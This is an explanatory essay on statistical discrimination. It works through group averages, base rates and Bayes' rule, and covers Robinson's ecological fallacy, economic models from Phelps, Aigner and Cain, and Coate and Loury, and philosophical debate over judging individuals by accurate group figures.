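# From group averages to judgments of individuals: statistical discrimination and whether statistical literacy reduces it

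## What a group average says about one person

People and institutions often judge a person partly by figures about a group the person belongs to. A car insurer charges a nineteen-year-old extra because drivers of that age have more accidents, even if this one drives carefully. An employer who believes that graduates of one college do worse at a job on average may reject an applicant from that college. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means treating people differently by group because group membership seems to predict something about them. The discrimination is called accurate if the belief about the group is true and inaccurate if it is false. *Taste-based discrimination* means treating people differently out of dislike for a group, whatever the decision-maker believes about its members' abilities. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1957.

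A better understanding of statistics would make some people discriminate less, but it can also increase discrimination. Some people wrongly assume that a group's average describes every member, and correcting this mistake benefits the members it misdescribes. People also give group statistics less weight than is mathematically correct, and fixing that can widen the gap in how they treat two groups.

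A *group average* is the mean of a quantity, such as a test score, across a group's members. *Within-group variation* is how much those members differ from one another. The *base rate* of a yes-or-no property, such as having had an accident last year, is the share of members who have it, before considering any other information about the individual. *Individual evidence*, which economists call a signal, is information about a particular person, such as a test result or a work record.

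### Two groups half a standard deviation apart

Suppose two groups of equal size take a test. The lower group averages 100 points and the higher group 105. In each group the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the members score within 10 points of their group's average.

Whether 5 points is a lot depends on that spread. *What Effect Size Is and Why It Is Important* (Coe, 2002) illustrates this with an experiment on 38 children, half of whom heard a story at 9am and half at 3pm. The morning group then answered an average of 15.2 out of 20 questions correctly, and the afternoon group 17.9. Dividing the gap of 2.7 by the standard deviation, 3.3, gives an effect size, or Cohen's *d*, of about 0.8. In the two-group example, the 5-point difference gives a *d* of 0.5.

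If we draw one person at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average will score better about 64% of the time. This figure is the *probability of superiority* (Kim et al., 2022). Each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. The 5-point gap between the averages is about 0.35 of that, and 64% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.35 standard deviations above its centre. Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator* gives the general formula, Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

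So a person who always bets on the member of the higher group loses 36 bets in 100, compared with 50 for someone who tosses a coin. The height gap between men and women is large, with a *d* of about 2, and a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time.

Guessing each person's score also shows how little a group average says about one person. Someone who doesn't know which group each person belongs to does best to guess 102.5 for everybody, and typically misses by 10.3 points. Someone who does know guesses 100 or 105 and typically misses by 10.0 points, an improvement of 0.3. Differences within the groups contribute 100 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the difference between the groups contributes 2.5², or 6.25, so group membership explains 6.25 out of 106.25, or about 6%, of the variance in scores.

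The picture changes at the top of the scale.

| Bar (points) | Lower group above the bar | Higher group above the bar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 110 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 120 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 130 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

The share of people scoring above 120, two standard deviations over the lower group's average, is about three times as large in the higher group. If a college admitted everyone who scored over 120 and no one else, three-quarters of its students would come from the higher group.

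Both results come from the same two curves. Near the middle, where most people are, the curves are almost equally tall, so most random pairs consist of two middling people whose individual differences far outweigh a 5-point gap. But a bell curve falls proportionally faster the further it gets from its centre, and the lower group's curve is always 5 points further into its decline. Each additional 10 points multiplies the ratio of the two curves' heights by about 1.65. The ratio grows without limit, but it applies to fewer and fewer people.

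The threefold figure compares the two groups' chances of clearing the bar. Among those who clear it, the lower group averages about 123.7 and the higher group about 124.4, so the 5-point gap shrinks to less than one point. An admissions officer who knows applicants' exact scores has no use for the group averages unless the test measures ability with some error. In that case, the group average keeps some predictive value, and economic models include a formula for how much.

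If scores don't follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average can be more likely to score lower than a random member of the other group. Suppose 80% of one group score 40 and the rest 95, while half of a second group score 45 and half 55. The first group has the higher average, 51 against 50, but a random member of it scores lower than a random member of the second group 80% of the time. At the extremes, small differences in spread can matter more than differences in averages. A group with an average of 101 and a standard deviation of 11 has about three times as large a share above 130 as a group with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An average doesn't show the spread or shape of a group's scores, and according to *One App to Rule Them All*, a guide to methods for comparing two groups, studies tend to report only the standardised gap between the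 averages.

### Being sure of the average

Researchers can know a group's average precisely and still know little about any one member. If they test 100 people from each group in the example, their estimate of the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 10,000 from each group, the standard error falls to 0.14, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the averages differ. But the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group is still 64%.

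Experts also confuse the two kinds of certainty. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with participants who included data scientists, university faculty and medical professionals. They concluded that emphasizing the precision of an estimate leads readers to misjudge how predictable individual outcomes are. Eckles (2023), in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, accepts that finding but warns against misreading the random-pair figure, which compares two different people and cannot show what would happen to one person under other conditions.

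He borrows an example from the statistician David Hand. Three patients would score 5, 1 and 3 without a treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. The treatment raises the scores of two of the three, yet a randomly chosen treated score is higher than a randomly chosen untreated one only a third of the time. By the same reasoning, the 64% does not explain why the groups differ, and it is not the chance that a given member of the lower group would have done better by belonging to the higher one.

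When group averages differ, readers supply their own explanation, and the way a chart presents the figures affects which one they favour. In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) showed 329 online participants a chart of restaurant servers' pay in four groups. Some saw bars showing only the averages, while others saw one dot per person plus a marker for the average. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with statements such as that one group probably works harder than another. Those who saw bars agreed more with such personal explanations, by about 7 points. The effect was modest, and bars differ from dots in other ways besides hiding the spread, so Holder and Xiong also compared charts that all used dots. Across four experiments, charts that hid the spread tended to encourage people to explain the gap by the character of the group. Participants rated explanations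 and made no decisions about hiring or pay, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people treat members of a group.

### Rates, and Bayes' rule

Base rates can cause a similar confusion. Suppose 2% of customers in one region and 1% in another file a false insurance claim. Customers in the first region are twice as likely to cheat, but 98% of them do not. An insurer that refused everyone in the first region would turn away 980 honest customers for every 20 dishonest ones.

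If the regions are equal in size, two-thirds of all false claims come from the first region. That figure is the region's share of all cheats, not the share of its customers who cheat, which is only 2%. The region's share of false claims also depends heavily on its size. If it held only a tenth of all customers, it would produce about 18% of the false claims, even though its residents would be exactly as honest as before.

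An insurer normally knows something about the particular claim as well. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for combining a base rate with individual evidence. In words: of all the people who show this evidence, find the share who have the property. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, write it in the standard form

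$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)+P(D\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

where *H* is the property (the claim is false), *D* is the evidence, *P(H)* is the base rate, and ¬*H* means that the claim is honest. A judgment that follows the rule is "Bayesian".

Suppose every customer files one claim, and an automatic check flags 80% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. In the first region, the check flags 16 of the 20 false claims and 98 of the 980 honest ones, so 14% of the 114 flagged claims are false. In the second region, it flags 8 false claims and 99 honest ones, so 7.5% of the flagged claims are false. A flagged claim is therefore about twice as likely to be false in the first region, but in both regions the great majority of flagged customers are honest.

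An investigator who reasons that a flagged claim is 80% likely to be false because the check catches 80% of false claims commits *base-rate neglect*, which means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. This investigator suspects far too many people and treats the two regions identically. Learning to apply Bayes' rule correctly would spare many honest customers from suspicion, but it would also lead the investigator to treat the regions differently.

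When the evidence about an individual is stronger, base rates matter much less. Suppose the investigator finds a forged receipt, which turns up with 80% of false claims and with only one honest claim in a thousand. By the same counting, the claim is now about 94% likely to be false if it comes from the first region and 89% if it comes from the second. An investigator who still regards the second customer as half as suspicious as the first commits *signal neglect*, also called conservatism, which means giving individual evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires and the group figure too much. Learning the rule would nearly close the gap in this investigator's judgments. The arithmetic cannot settle whether closing or opening such a gap is fair or lawful.

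### When the figures describe places instead of people

The 2% in the example comes from counting individuals. Many published figures instead relate the make-up of areas to what happens there. For example, they might show whether districts with more immigrants have more crime. Inferring a fact about individuals from such a pattern is called the *ecological fallacy*.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, is the classic demonstration that a correlation between groups can run opposite to the correlation among individuals. In the 1930 United States census, about 1.3 million of 13.2 million foreign-born people were illiterate (9.9%), compared with 2.6 million of 84.1 million native-born people (3.1%). The individual correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.118, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no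 linear relationship. Across the states, however, a higher share of foreign-born residents went with less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the natives could read. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, but their corrected state correlation, −0.46, is still negative.

District totals cannot show whether immigrants are less likely than natives to be able to read. Suppose District A has 100 residents, of whom 20 are foreign-born and 4 cannot read, and District B has 100 residents, of whom 2 are foreign-born and 10 cannot read. The people who cannot read might be 3 immigrants and 1 native in A, and 1 immigrant and 9 natives in B. In that case, 18% of all immigrants cannot read, against 6% of natives. But the totals would be the same if all 14 were natives.

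Even when a correlation between group averages has the same direction as the correlation among individuals, its strength can be very different. Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 between being Black and being illiterate among individuals in 1930. The correlation was 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine large Census Bureau divisions. Averaging over larger areas removes more of the variation between people, so the correlation looks stronger even as it describes individuals less well. Robinson wrote that area correlations "cannot" stand in for individual ones, which is a little strong, since he allowed that the two could coincide in theory. But he thought the necessary conditions were far from anything found in real data.

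### Three things called statistical literacy

Avoiding all these mistakes takes several kinds of competence, and "statistical literacy" can refer to more than one of them. *Statistical Literacy*, a research review by Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, found no agreed definition. Tests for students focus on knowledge of concepts, while definitions for the general public put more weight on critical judgment. *Adults' Statistical Literacy* (Gal, 2002) describes an ability to interpret, evaluate and communicate statistical messages, and its definition includes motivation as well as ability. Gal repeats this definition in a later paper, *Understanding statistical literacy*.

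Most people cannot apply statistical rules, such as Bayes' rule or the definition of a standard deviation, to a case that does not look like a textbook exercise, even when they know the rules and the problem contains every number they need. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a pooled analysis of earlier experiments in which 4% of participants solved Bayesian problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as counts of people. In the paper's own experiment, many participants who received counts turned them back into probabilities and got confused. Results vary with the task, and Fenwick and colleagues report that typically 20 to 50% of people solve problems stated in counts.

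A person can be skilled with the rules and still not know the true figures. An investigator might apply Bayes' rule flawlessly but believe that 10% of the first region's customers file false claims, when the true figure is 2%. This investigator would estimate a 47% chance that a flagged claim is false, more than three times the correct 14%. A colleague may know the 2% figure and still think that a customer from that region is probably a cheat. A course in statistics might help the colleague, but the investigator needs the correct figure.

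## Economic models of statistical discrimination

A test score reflects both ability and luck, such as a bad night's sleep or a question the candidate happened to revise. An employer who cares only about ability has to guess how much of the score is luck, and the group average helps with that guess. Edmund Phelps built a model of discrimination on this idea in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, simplified the model and worked out what it does and does not explain.

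### The employer's best estimate

In the model, a worker's score equals true ability plus a random error. Ability and error both follow bell curves, and the error averages zero. Employers see the score and the worker's group, and they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. The *reliability* of the score, *r*, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability:

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{ability})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{ability})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

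The employer's best estimate of a worker's ability is then

$$r\times\text{score}+(1-r)\times\text{group average}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to bell curves, with the group average serving as the base rate and the score as the evidence about the individual.

Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points in each group and a reliability of 0.6, so that ability accounts for 60 of the 100 points of variance and luck for 40. An applicant from a group that averages 100 scores 110. Among people with that score, those of ability 105 who were lucky outnumber those of ability 115 who were unlucky, because an ability of 115 is rarer. The best estimate of the applicant's ability is therefore below 110. It weights the score by the reliability and the group average by the remainder, which gives 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 100 = 106. For an applicant with the same score from a group that averages 95, the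 estimate is 104. An employer who has the right averages and makes no mistake therefore rates two people with identical scores differently.

The gap between the estimates for two applicants with the same score is (1 − *r*) times the gap between their group averages, where *r* is the test's reliability. At a reliability of 0.9, the estimates for two applicants who score 110 are 109 and 108.5. The gap shrinks from the full 5 points at a reliability of 0 to nothing at a reliability of 1. At a reliability of 0.6, an applicant from the lower group has to score about 113.3 to receive the same estimate as an applicant from the higher group who scores 110.

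### Equal ability, unequal pay

Aigner and Cain do not regard different pay for the same score as discrimination. Among people who score 110, those from the group with the higher average are 2 points higher in ability on average, so equal pay would underpay them. Aigner and Cain think the relevant comparison is between people of the same ability.

But the formula also treats equally able people unequally. If two people from different groups both have a true ability of 110, their scores will average 110 over many tests, but employers will on average estimate the person from the higher group at 106 and the person from the lower group at 104. The difference is starker if an employer hires only people with an estimated ability of at least 105. Applicants from the higher group then need a score of 108.3, and applicants from the lower group need 111.7. A person whose true ability is 110 has about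 a 60% chance of getting the job if they are from the higher group and about a 40% chance if they are from the lower group.

Each group still earns exactly what it produces on average, 100 and 95. Aigner and Cain say that group discrimination exists only when a group's average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity, so this case doesn't meet their definition. They trace the injustice to unequal schooling and training before people start work, but they still call the unequal treatment of equally able people "profoundly disturbing".

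An employer could avoid it by paying everyone according to the raw score, since people of equal ability have equal scores on average. But raw scores are worse estimates of ability. With an imperfect test and unequal averages, no employer can both pay people by the best available estimate and pay equally able people equally. More reliable evidence reduces this conflict. If luck mattered less and the reliability rose to 0.9, the two applicants' chances of clearing the bar of 105 would be about 96% and 93%. Aigner and Cain found this somewhat reassuring, because employers learn more about workers over time.

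### When the score is noisier for one group

A different problem arises when the groups have the same average ability but the test measures it less reliably for one of them. Phelps assumed in most of his paper that scores were more reliable for Black workers than for white ones. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) predicted college grades less reliably for Black students.

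Suppose both groups average 100 and have the same spread of ability, but the test's reliability is 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for the other. A score of 120 leads to an estimated ability of 118 in the well-measured group and 112 in the poorly measured one. For a score of 80, the estimates are 82 and 88. If pay follows these estimates, strong candidates from the poorly measured group earn less than equally strong candidates from the other group, and weak candidates earn more than their counterparts, although average pay is the same in both groups.

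Aigner and Cain describe two ways in which an average gap could still appear. One is that employers dislike risk. After seeing the score, the employer's estimate is typically off by 2.4 points for a member of the well-measured group and by 4.9 points for a member of the other, and a cautious employer pays less when the estimate is less certain. They doubt that this explains much. The pay gap they had in mind, perhaps 10 to 30% between Black and white workers with equal schooling, seemed too large to be a risk premium. Large firms can absorb a few bad hires, and less cautious employers could profit by hiring the underpaid workers, which would push up their wages.

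Noisy scores can also affect a group's chances when employers use a cutoff. If an employer hires only people with an estimated ability of at least 110, a member of the well-measured group needs a score of 111.1 and a member of the poorly measured group needs 116.7. About 8.7% of the well-measured group meets the cutoff, against 4.8% of the other, although the two groups are identical in ability. With a cutoff of 95, which is below the average, the poorly measured group does better, with about 80% meeting it against 75% of the well-measured group. So noisy scores hurt a group when few applicants are selected and help it when most are. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than the labour market.

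They concluded that statistical theories probably don't explain most discrimination at work. This conclusion relies on the assumptions that employers who misjudged a group's average would lose money to better-informed rivals, and that employers' beliefs did not affect the averages themselves. Later models drop one or the other of these assumptions.

### Expectations that make themselves true

In 1973 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that workers decide how much skill to acquire based partly on how they expect employers to treat them. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the low expectation becomes accurate. In Arrow's model the group ends up with lower wages for the same work. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) instead assumes equal pay for equal work, as the law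 requires, and lets employers discriminate when deciding who gets the better job.

In their model, workers first decide whether to pay for training, which costs some people more than others. Employers then see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained. They give the better job to a worker if the chance that he or she is qualified is high enough. The model is in equilibrium when the share of workers employers expect to have trained in each group equals the share that actually trains.

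An example with made-up numbers, based on a test that Coate and Loury use, shows how two identical groups can end up with different outcomes. Trained workers pass the test 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. An unqualified worker in the better job loses the employer three times as much as a qualified one brings in, so the employer wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is qualified before assigning them to it. The cost of training varies from worker to worker, spread evenly between zero and the full value of the better job.

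| | Green workers | Blue workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers expect to have trained | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Employer's response to an unclear result | gives the job | refuses |
| Trained worker's chance of the job | 100% | 40% |
| Untrained worker's chance of the job | 20% | 0% |
| Share of the group for whom training pays | 80% | 40% |

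Training raises a green worker's chance of getting the job by 80 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for any green worker whose training costs less than 80% of the job's value. It raises a blue worker's chance by only 40 points, so the training must cost less than 40% of that value to be worthwhile. Employers' expectations of both groups come true, and a trained blue worker is less than half as likely to get the job as an equally trained green worker.

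The employers in this example know the right figures and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they may still mistake the difference for a natural limitation of blue workers. Coate and Loury think that real stereotypes often involve this mistake, but their result does not depend on it. Even an employer who understood the mechanism could not stop it alone, because workers choose whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

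Overly optimistic employers could produce a better outcome here than accurate ones. If all employers wrongly believed that 60% of blue workers had trained, they would be 82% sure that a blue worker with an unclear result had trained, and would give that worker the job. Training would then be worthwhile for 80% of blue workers, so the share who trained would soon exceed 60%. Coate and Loury show that both workers and employers do better in the equilibrium with higher expectations.

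Governments might try to force the change. A rule that employers must treat equal test results equally would work, but to enforce it a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees. Coate and Loury therefore study a cruder form of affirmative action, which requires employers to put the same share of each group into the better job. This sometimes eliminates the stereotype. They suggest as a rule of thumb that it will do so if the test is fairly uninformative, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the best incentives.

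In other cases employers comply by lowering the standard for the group they distrust, which weakens its members' reason to train. This can happen in the green and blue example if green workers make up nine-tenths of the workforce, because employers would then rather relax the standard for blue workers than tighten it for green ones. Employers must place 84% of each group in the job. If they give it to three-quarters of the blue workers who fail the test, an untrained blue worker has an 80% chance of the job, and training adds only 20 points. The share of blue workers who train falls from 40% to 20%, and employers correctly think worse of them than before. The same rule also permits an equilibrium in which 80% of each group trains, and which one comes about depends on what employers expect. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than forcing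 employers to promote them.

Aigner and Cain had criticized Michael Spence's earlier model of this kind, arguing that capable workers know their own ability and could offer employers a deal, such as accepting lower pay at first in exchange for a lower hiring standard. Coate and Loury's model fixes wages and does not allow such deals. It also leaves out competition among employers with different beliefs, and Coate and Loury acknowledge that competition might erode discriminatory beliefs in the long run.

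### When employers have the group wrong

Employers may also be mistaken about a group. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) takes the Phelps and Aigner-Cain model and separates a group's true make-up from what employers believe it to be. In its simplest example, each worker produces either 1 or 0. A share *p* of the group is productive, but employers believe the share is *q*.

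If employers know nothing about individuals, they pay everyone in a group *q*, the share they believe is productive. If they know everything, they pay productive workers 1 and the others 0, which averages *p*, the true share. Full information therefore moves a group's average pay from *q* to *p*, raising it if employers underrate the group and lowering it if they overrate the group. Suppose half of each of two groups is productive, but employers believe the share is 75% in one and 25% in the other. With no information about individuals, the overrated group earns 0.75 on average and the underrated group 0.25. With full information, both earn 0.5.

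When employers hold inaccurate beliefs, the group they rate higher and measure better can earn less. Suppose employers rate one group at 80% and another at 75%, when the true figure for both is 50%, and they observe ability perfectly in the first group but not at all in the second. Workers in the first group are paid for their actual ability and earn 0.5 on average, while workers in the second are paid according to employers' inflated belief and earn 0.75.

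Better information also helps firms put people in the right jobs. Escudé and colleagues therefore split the effect of information on a group's average pay into two parts. The *instrumental* part comes from better matching of workers to tasks and is never negative. The *perception-correcting* part comes from beliefs moving towards the truth. It raises the pay of an underrated group and lowers the pay of an overrated one, provided that skilled workers do better at every task and better test results indicate more skill.

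In an earlier model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, with normally distributed abilities and a single kind of evaluation, better information about individuals always narrows a gap that comes from false beliefs. Escudé and colleagues show that this holds more generally in two situations. In the first, employers overrate one group and underrate the other, and the information improves too little to change who does which task. In the second, the new information is almost complete, so beliefs about the group hardly matter. Outside these cases the gap can grow.

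They prove this with a firm that has two jobs. In the simple job a skilled worker produces 1 and an unskilled worker produces 0. In the demanding job a skilled worker produces 4 and an unskilled worker loses the firm 4. Half of each group is skilled, and employers again believe 75% and 25%. Everyone takes a test that gives the right answer with a certain probability. Working through their formulas gives these averages:

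| Accuracy of the test | Average pay, overrated group | Average pay, underrated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

As the test's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gap widens. Members of the overrated group who pass are already in the demanding job, where extra confidence is worth a lot. Members of the underrated group who pass still look too risky for that job and stay in the simple one, where extra confidence is worth little. A pass gets them promoted only when accuracy exceeds 80%, and the gap then closes quickly.

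Such a result bears on policies including rules about hiring tests, transparency requirements and software that screens applicants. The paper is pure theory and does not establish how often real labour markets resemble the middle rows of the table. In real data it is also hard to tell whether an employer holds a false belief or dislikes the group. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) examine this problem in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*.

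The mathematics can also describe a case in which employers are right about both groups and *p* describes a selected set of people with equal skills. A *correspondence study*, in which researchers send employers matched fictional CVs, is close to this case. Whether extra information narrows or widens the gap in replies may then depend on which CVs the researchers chose.

### Evidence that carries earlier discrimination

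All these models treat the score as a fact about the person. The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas argue that this is too narrow, because earlier decisions, some of them discriminatory, help produce the CV, the reference or the test result. They distinguish *direct* discrimination, which is treating people with the same record differently, from *systemic* discrimination, which arises when equally qualified people have different records.

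Suppose two groups have the same average ability of 100, but past managers gave members of one group reviews 5 points too low. A new employer who ignores group membership takes the reviews at face value and estimates everyone's ability using a reliability of 0.6 and an average of 100. Two people of ability 110, one from each group, have reviews that average 110 and 105, so the employer's estimates average 106 and 103. Because this employer treats identical records identically, a correspondence study, in which researchers send out matched records, would find no discrimination.

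Aigner and Cain mention this kind of bias in a footnote and dismiss it as "inconsequential". In the model, an employer who knows that the reviews are 5 points too low can add 5 points. But the employer has to know about the bias and use group membership to correct for it, so a strict rule against considering the group would preserve the 3-point gap.

The correction does not help if earlier discrimination lowered the ability itself, for example through worse schools. The record is then accurate, and whether the two people count as equally qualified depends on when in their lives they are compared. Aigner and Cain, like Escudé and colleagues, deliberately set such earlier inequalities aside to isolate what happens in the labour market. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) groups together other models, which locate discrimination in social norms and the design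 of institutions.

### Can ignoring the group improve the estimate?

Phelps's employer uses group membership because it makes the estimate more accurate. In *When Less Is More*, Csaszar, Jue-Rajasingh and Jensen (2023) dispute that it usually does. Their model draws on psychological research on heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information. In the model, even small inconsistencies in how a manager weighs information can make predictions that use the group less accurate than predictions that ignore it. The model also allows for an uncertain environment and biased readings of productivity, but inconsistency matters most, according to *Discrimination Isn’t Just Unethical — It’s Inefficient*, a summary by Rice Business, where one of them works. A manager's mood or an ambiguous piece of information changes the weight he or she gives the same fact from one day to the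 next.

In the example of groups averaging 100 and 95, with a reliability of 0.6, an employer who uses the groups correctly typically misses a worker's true ability by 4.90 points. An employer who ignores the groups and shrinks every score towards the overall average of 97.5 typically misses by 4.99 points, so group membership improves the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. If considering the group also makes the employer's estimates vary at random by more than about one point, the employer would do better to ignore it.

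The argument is sound for modest group differences and reasonably good individual evidence, but it weakens as the difference grows. With 15 points between the averages instead of 5, the variation in a person's judgments would have to exceed about 2.4 points to cancel the advantage. The argument also doesn't apply to software that gives the same weight to the same fact every time, because such software keeps the small advantage. The Rice Business summary acknowledges that, for this reason, AI could make statistical discrimination easier to justify.

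A company therefore has to show both that the group averages differ and that its managers apply the difference consistently enough to benefit from it before it can defend their use of group membership. Training managers to be consistent would strengthen the company's case for using group membership, which is not the effect most people want from a statistics course.

### What a course in statistics could change

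As with the insurance investigators, the effect of a course depends on the mistake an employer starts with. With a reliability of 0.6, the correct estimates for the two applicants who both score 110 are 2 points apart.

An employer who gives the score only half the weight it deserves estimates 103 and 99.5 for the two applicants. Learning the formula would cut this gap from 3.5 points to 2. Employers in the experiments of *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination* made this kind of error, called signal neglect. An employer who takes scores at face value rates both applicants at 110, so learning the formula would open a gap of 2 points. A third employer uses the formula correctly but believes that the lower group averages 85, which puts the estimates 6 points apart. Only learning the true average would reduce that gap to 2.

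None of the three can reduce the gap below 2 by reasoning better. The remaining gap would shrink if the test became more reliable or the group averages moved closer together. An employer who wanted to close it immediately would have to stop using the group average and accept some loss of accuracy. Coate and Loury's employers are even harder to help because their figures about blue workers are already correct. Those figures would change only if all the employers' expectations changed, or if blue workers' gains from training did.

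## Whether it is wrong to judge a person by an accurate group figure

Two applicants may have the same score, yet an employer may rate one lower because of a group average. Even if that rating is correct, the lower-rated applicant may have a complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether the complaint is sound and what would justify it. Judges have also ruled on such complaints in cases about beer, pensions and insurance.

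### Schauer's defence of generalization

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote the best-known defence of judging by group figures, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He calls a generalization spurious if no statistics support it, as with claims about star signs. Most useful generalizations have statistical support but also exceptions, and Schauer thinks people cannot manage without such generalizations.

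One of Schauer's examples is the pit bull. Many American towns banned the breed after a series of attacks in the 1980s, and some owners complained of a canine version of racism, according to the Harvard Gazette (2003). Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* reports that pit bulls accounted for 20 of the 28 recorded human deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987, although only 1% of American dogs were pit bulls. That makes a pit bull about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But if the country had 50 million dogs, half a million were pit bulls, and there was one death for every 25,000 of them over five years. Schauer accepts that most pit bulls are probably harmless. He defends such rules because judging each case separately can cost too much and leaves room for error.

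People who object to group figures usually want decisions to rest on evidence about the individual. Schauer replies that such evidence depends on generalizations too. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), his draft chapter for the book, begins with a real case. In January 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but she could show that only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. The judge refused to let the jury consider her claim, and the state's highest court agreed, although a civil claim normally needs only a probability above one half.

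Law teachers use a simpler version, in which a bus hits a car at night and 80% of the town's buses belong to the Blue Bus Company. Most American courts would reject a claim based on that figure alone. Yet a court would hear a witness who recognized the company's bus, even if witnesses get this right only 80% of the time. In a town with two bus companies of equal size, that testimony also makes the company 80% likely to be responsible. Anyone who trusts the witness is relying on a generalization about how well people see at night.

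The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the difference is causal. The bus that hit the car caused the witness's report, but it did not cause the company to own 80% of the buses. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) develops the same intuition formally. It accepts Schauer's point that all evidence relies on generalizations, but argues that some evidence is still specific to the case, and that a profile, which is not specific to the case, does nothing to show guilt.

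This distinction helps less with decisions about the future. A test score resembles the witness's report, because the applicant's ability helped to cause it. But a pension fund has to set a healthy thirty-year-old's contributions before anything has happened that could reveal when she will die.

It also matters whether the decision is all or nothing. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators and only 499 tickets sold. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, but Cohen thought it would be profoundly unjust to hold any one of them liable on that basis. Schauer notes that a statistician would charge everybody about half the ticket price. Insurers do something similar when they spread the expected cost of accidents over all young drivers. Hiring can't be divided this way, because an employer who is 60% sure of an applicant must still either hire or reject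 them.

Schauer thinks some accurate generalizations are unfair to use. He accepts that a society can have good reason to rule out using race even where it is predictive, partly because people who are allowed to consider it tend to give it too much weight.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

In *Differences That Make a Difference* (2022), Hinsch describes a well-qualified young woman whom an employer might pass over because women more often leave their jobs to raise children. She has never considered leaving, and she protests, "Don't judge me by my group!" Many philosophers agree that she has a right to be treated as an individual, but they define that right differently.

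The simplest definition of treating someone as an individual is Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's, from 2011. It requires taking into account all the relevant information about the person that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, apply this to a college admissions officer, Parker, who barely glances at an applicant's CV and rejects him because his name, Muhammad, suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. By this definition, Parker does not treat Muhammad as an individual, because the CV was more informative about him than the crime rate.

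Under this definition, an employer who combines test scores with the group average treats every applicant as an individual, because the employer is using all the available information. Leaving out the group average for the sake of fairness means failing to treat applicants as individuals, because it ignores some of that information.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen replaces a particular way of wronging a person with a general duty to be careful with evidence. A geologist who ignores half her samples breaks the same duty, but she does not wrong the rocks. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson grounds the right to be treated as an individual in autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he explains that this requires paying due attention to what a person's own choices reveal about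 them. Parker fails this requirement too, because he assumes that Muhammad's group determines his conduct.

But Eidelson also argues that respect never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts, and that it sometimes requires attention to race, for example to correct for biased past reviews.

Munch and Knudsen object that people can violate someone's autonomy without ignoring their individuality. A person whom the state wrongly locks up has a serious complaint, but it need not be that the state ignored their individuality. They propose instead that people are owed recognition as agents who act on their own beliefs and intentions, including as members of groups that act together. A racial group has no intentions of its own, so Parker can't learn anything about what Muhammad has done or plans to do from Muhammad's membership of one.

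Neither account gives much support to a woman who objects that her pension fund charges her more because women live longer. Her choices partly determine whether she lives to ninety, but living that long is mostly not something she does. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition doesn't support her objection either if the fund has considered everything it could reasonably find out.

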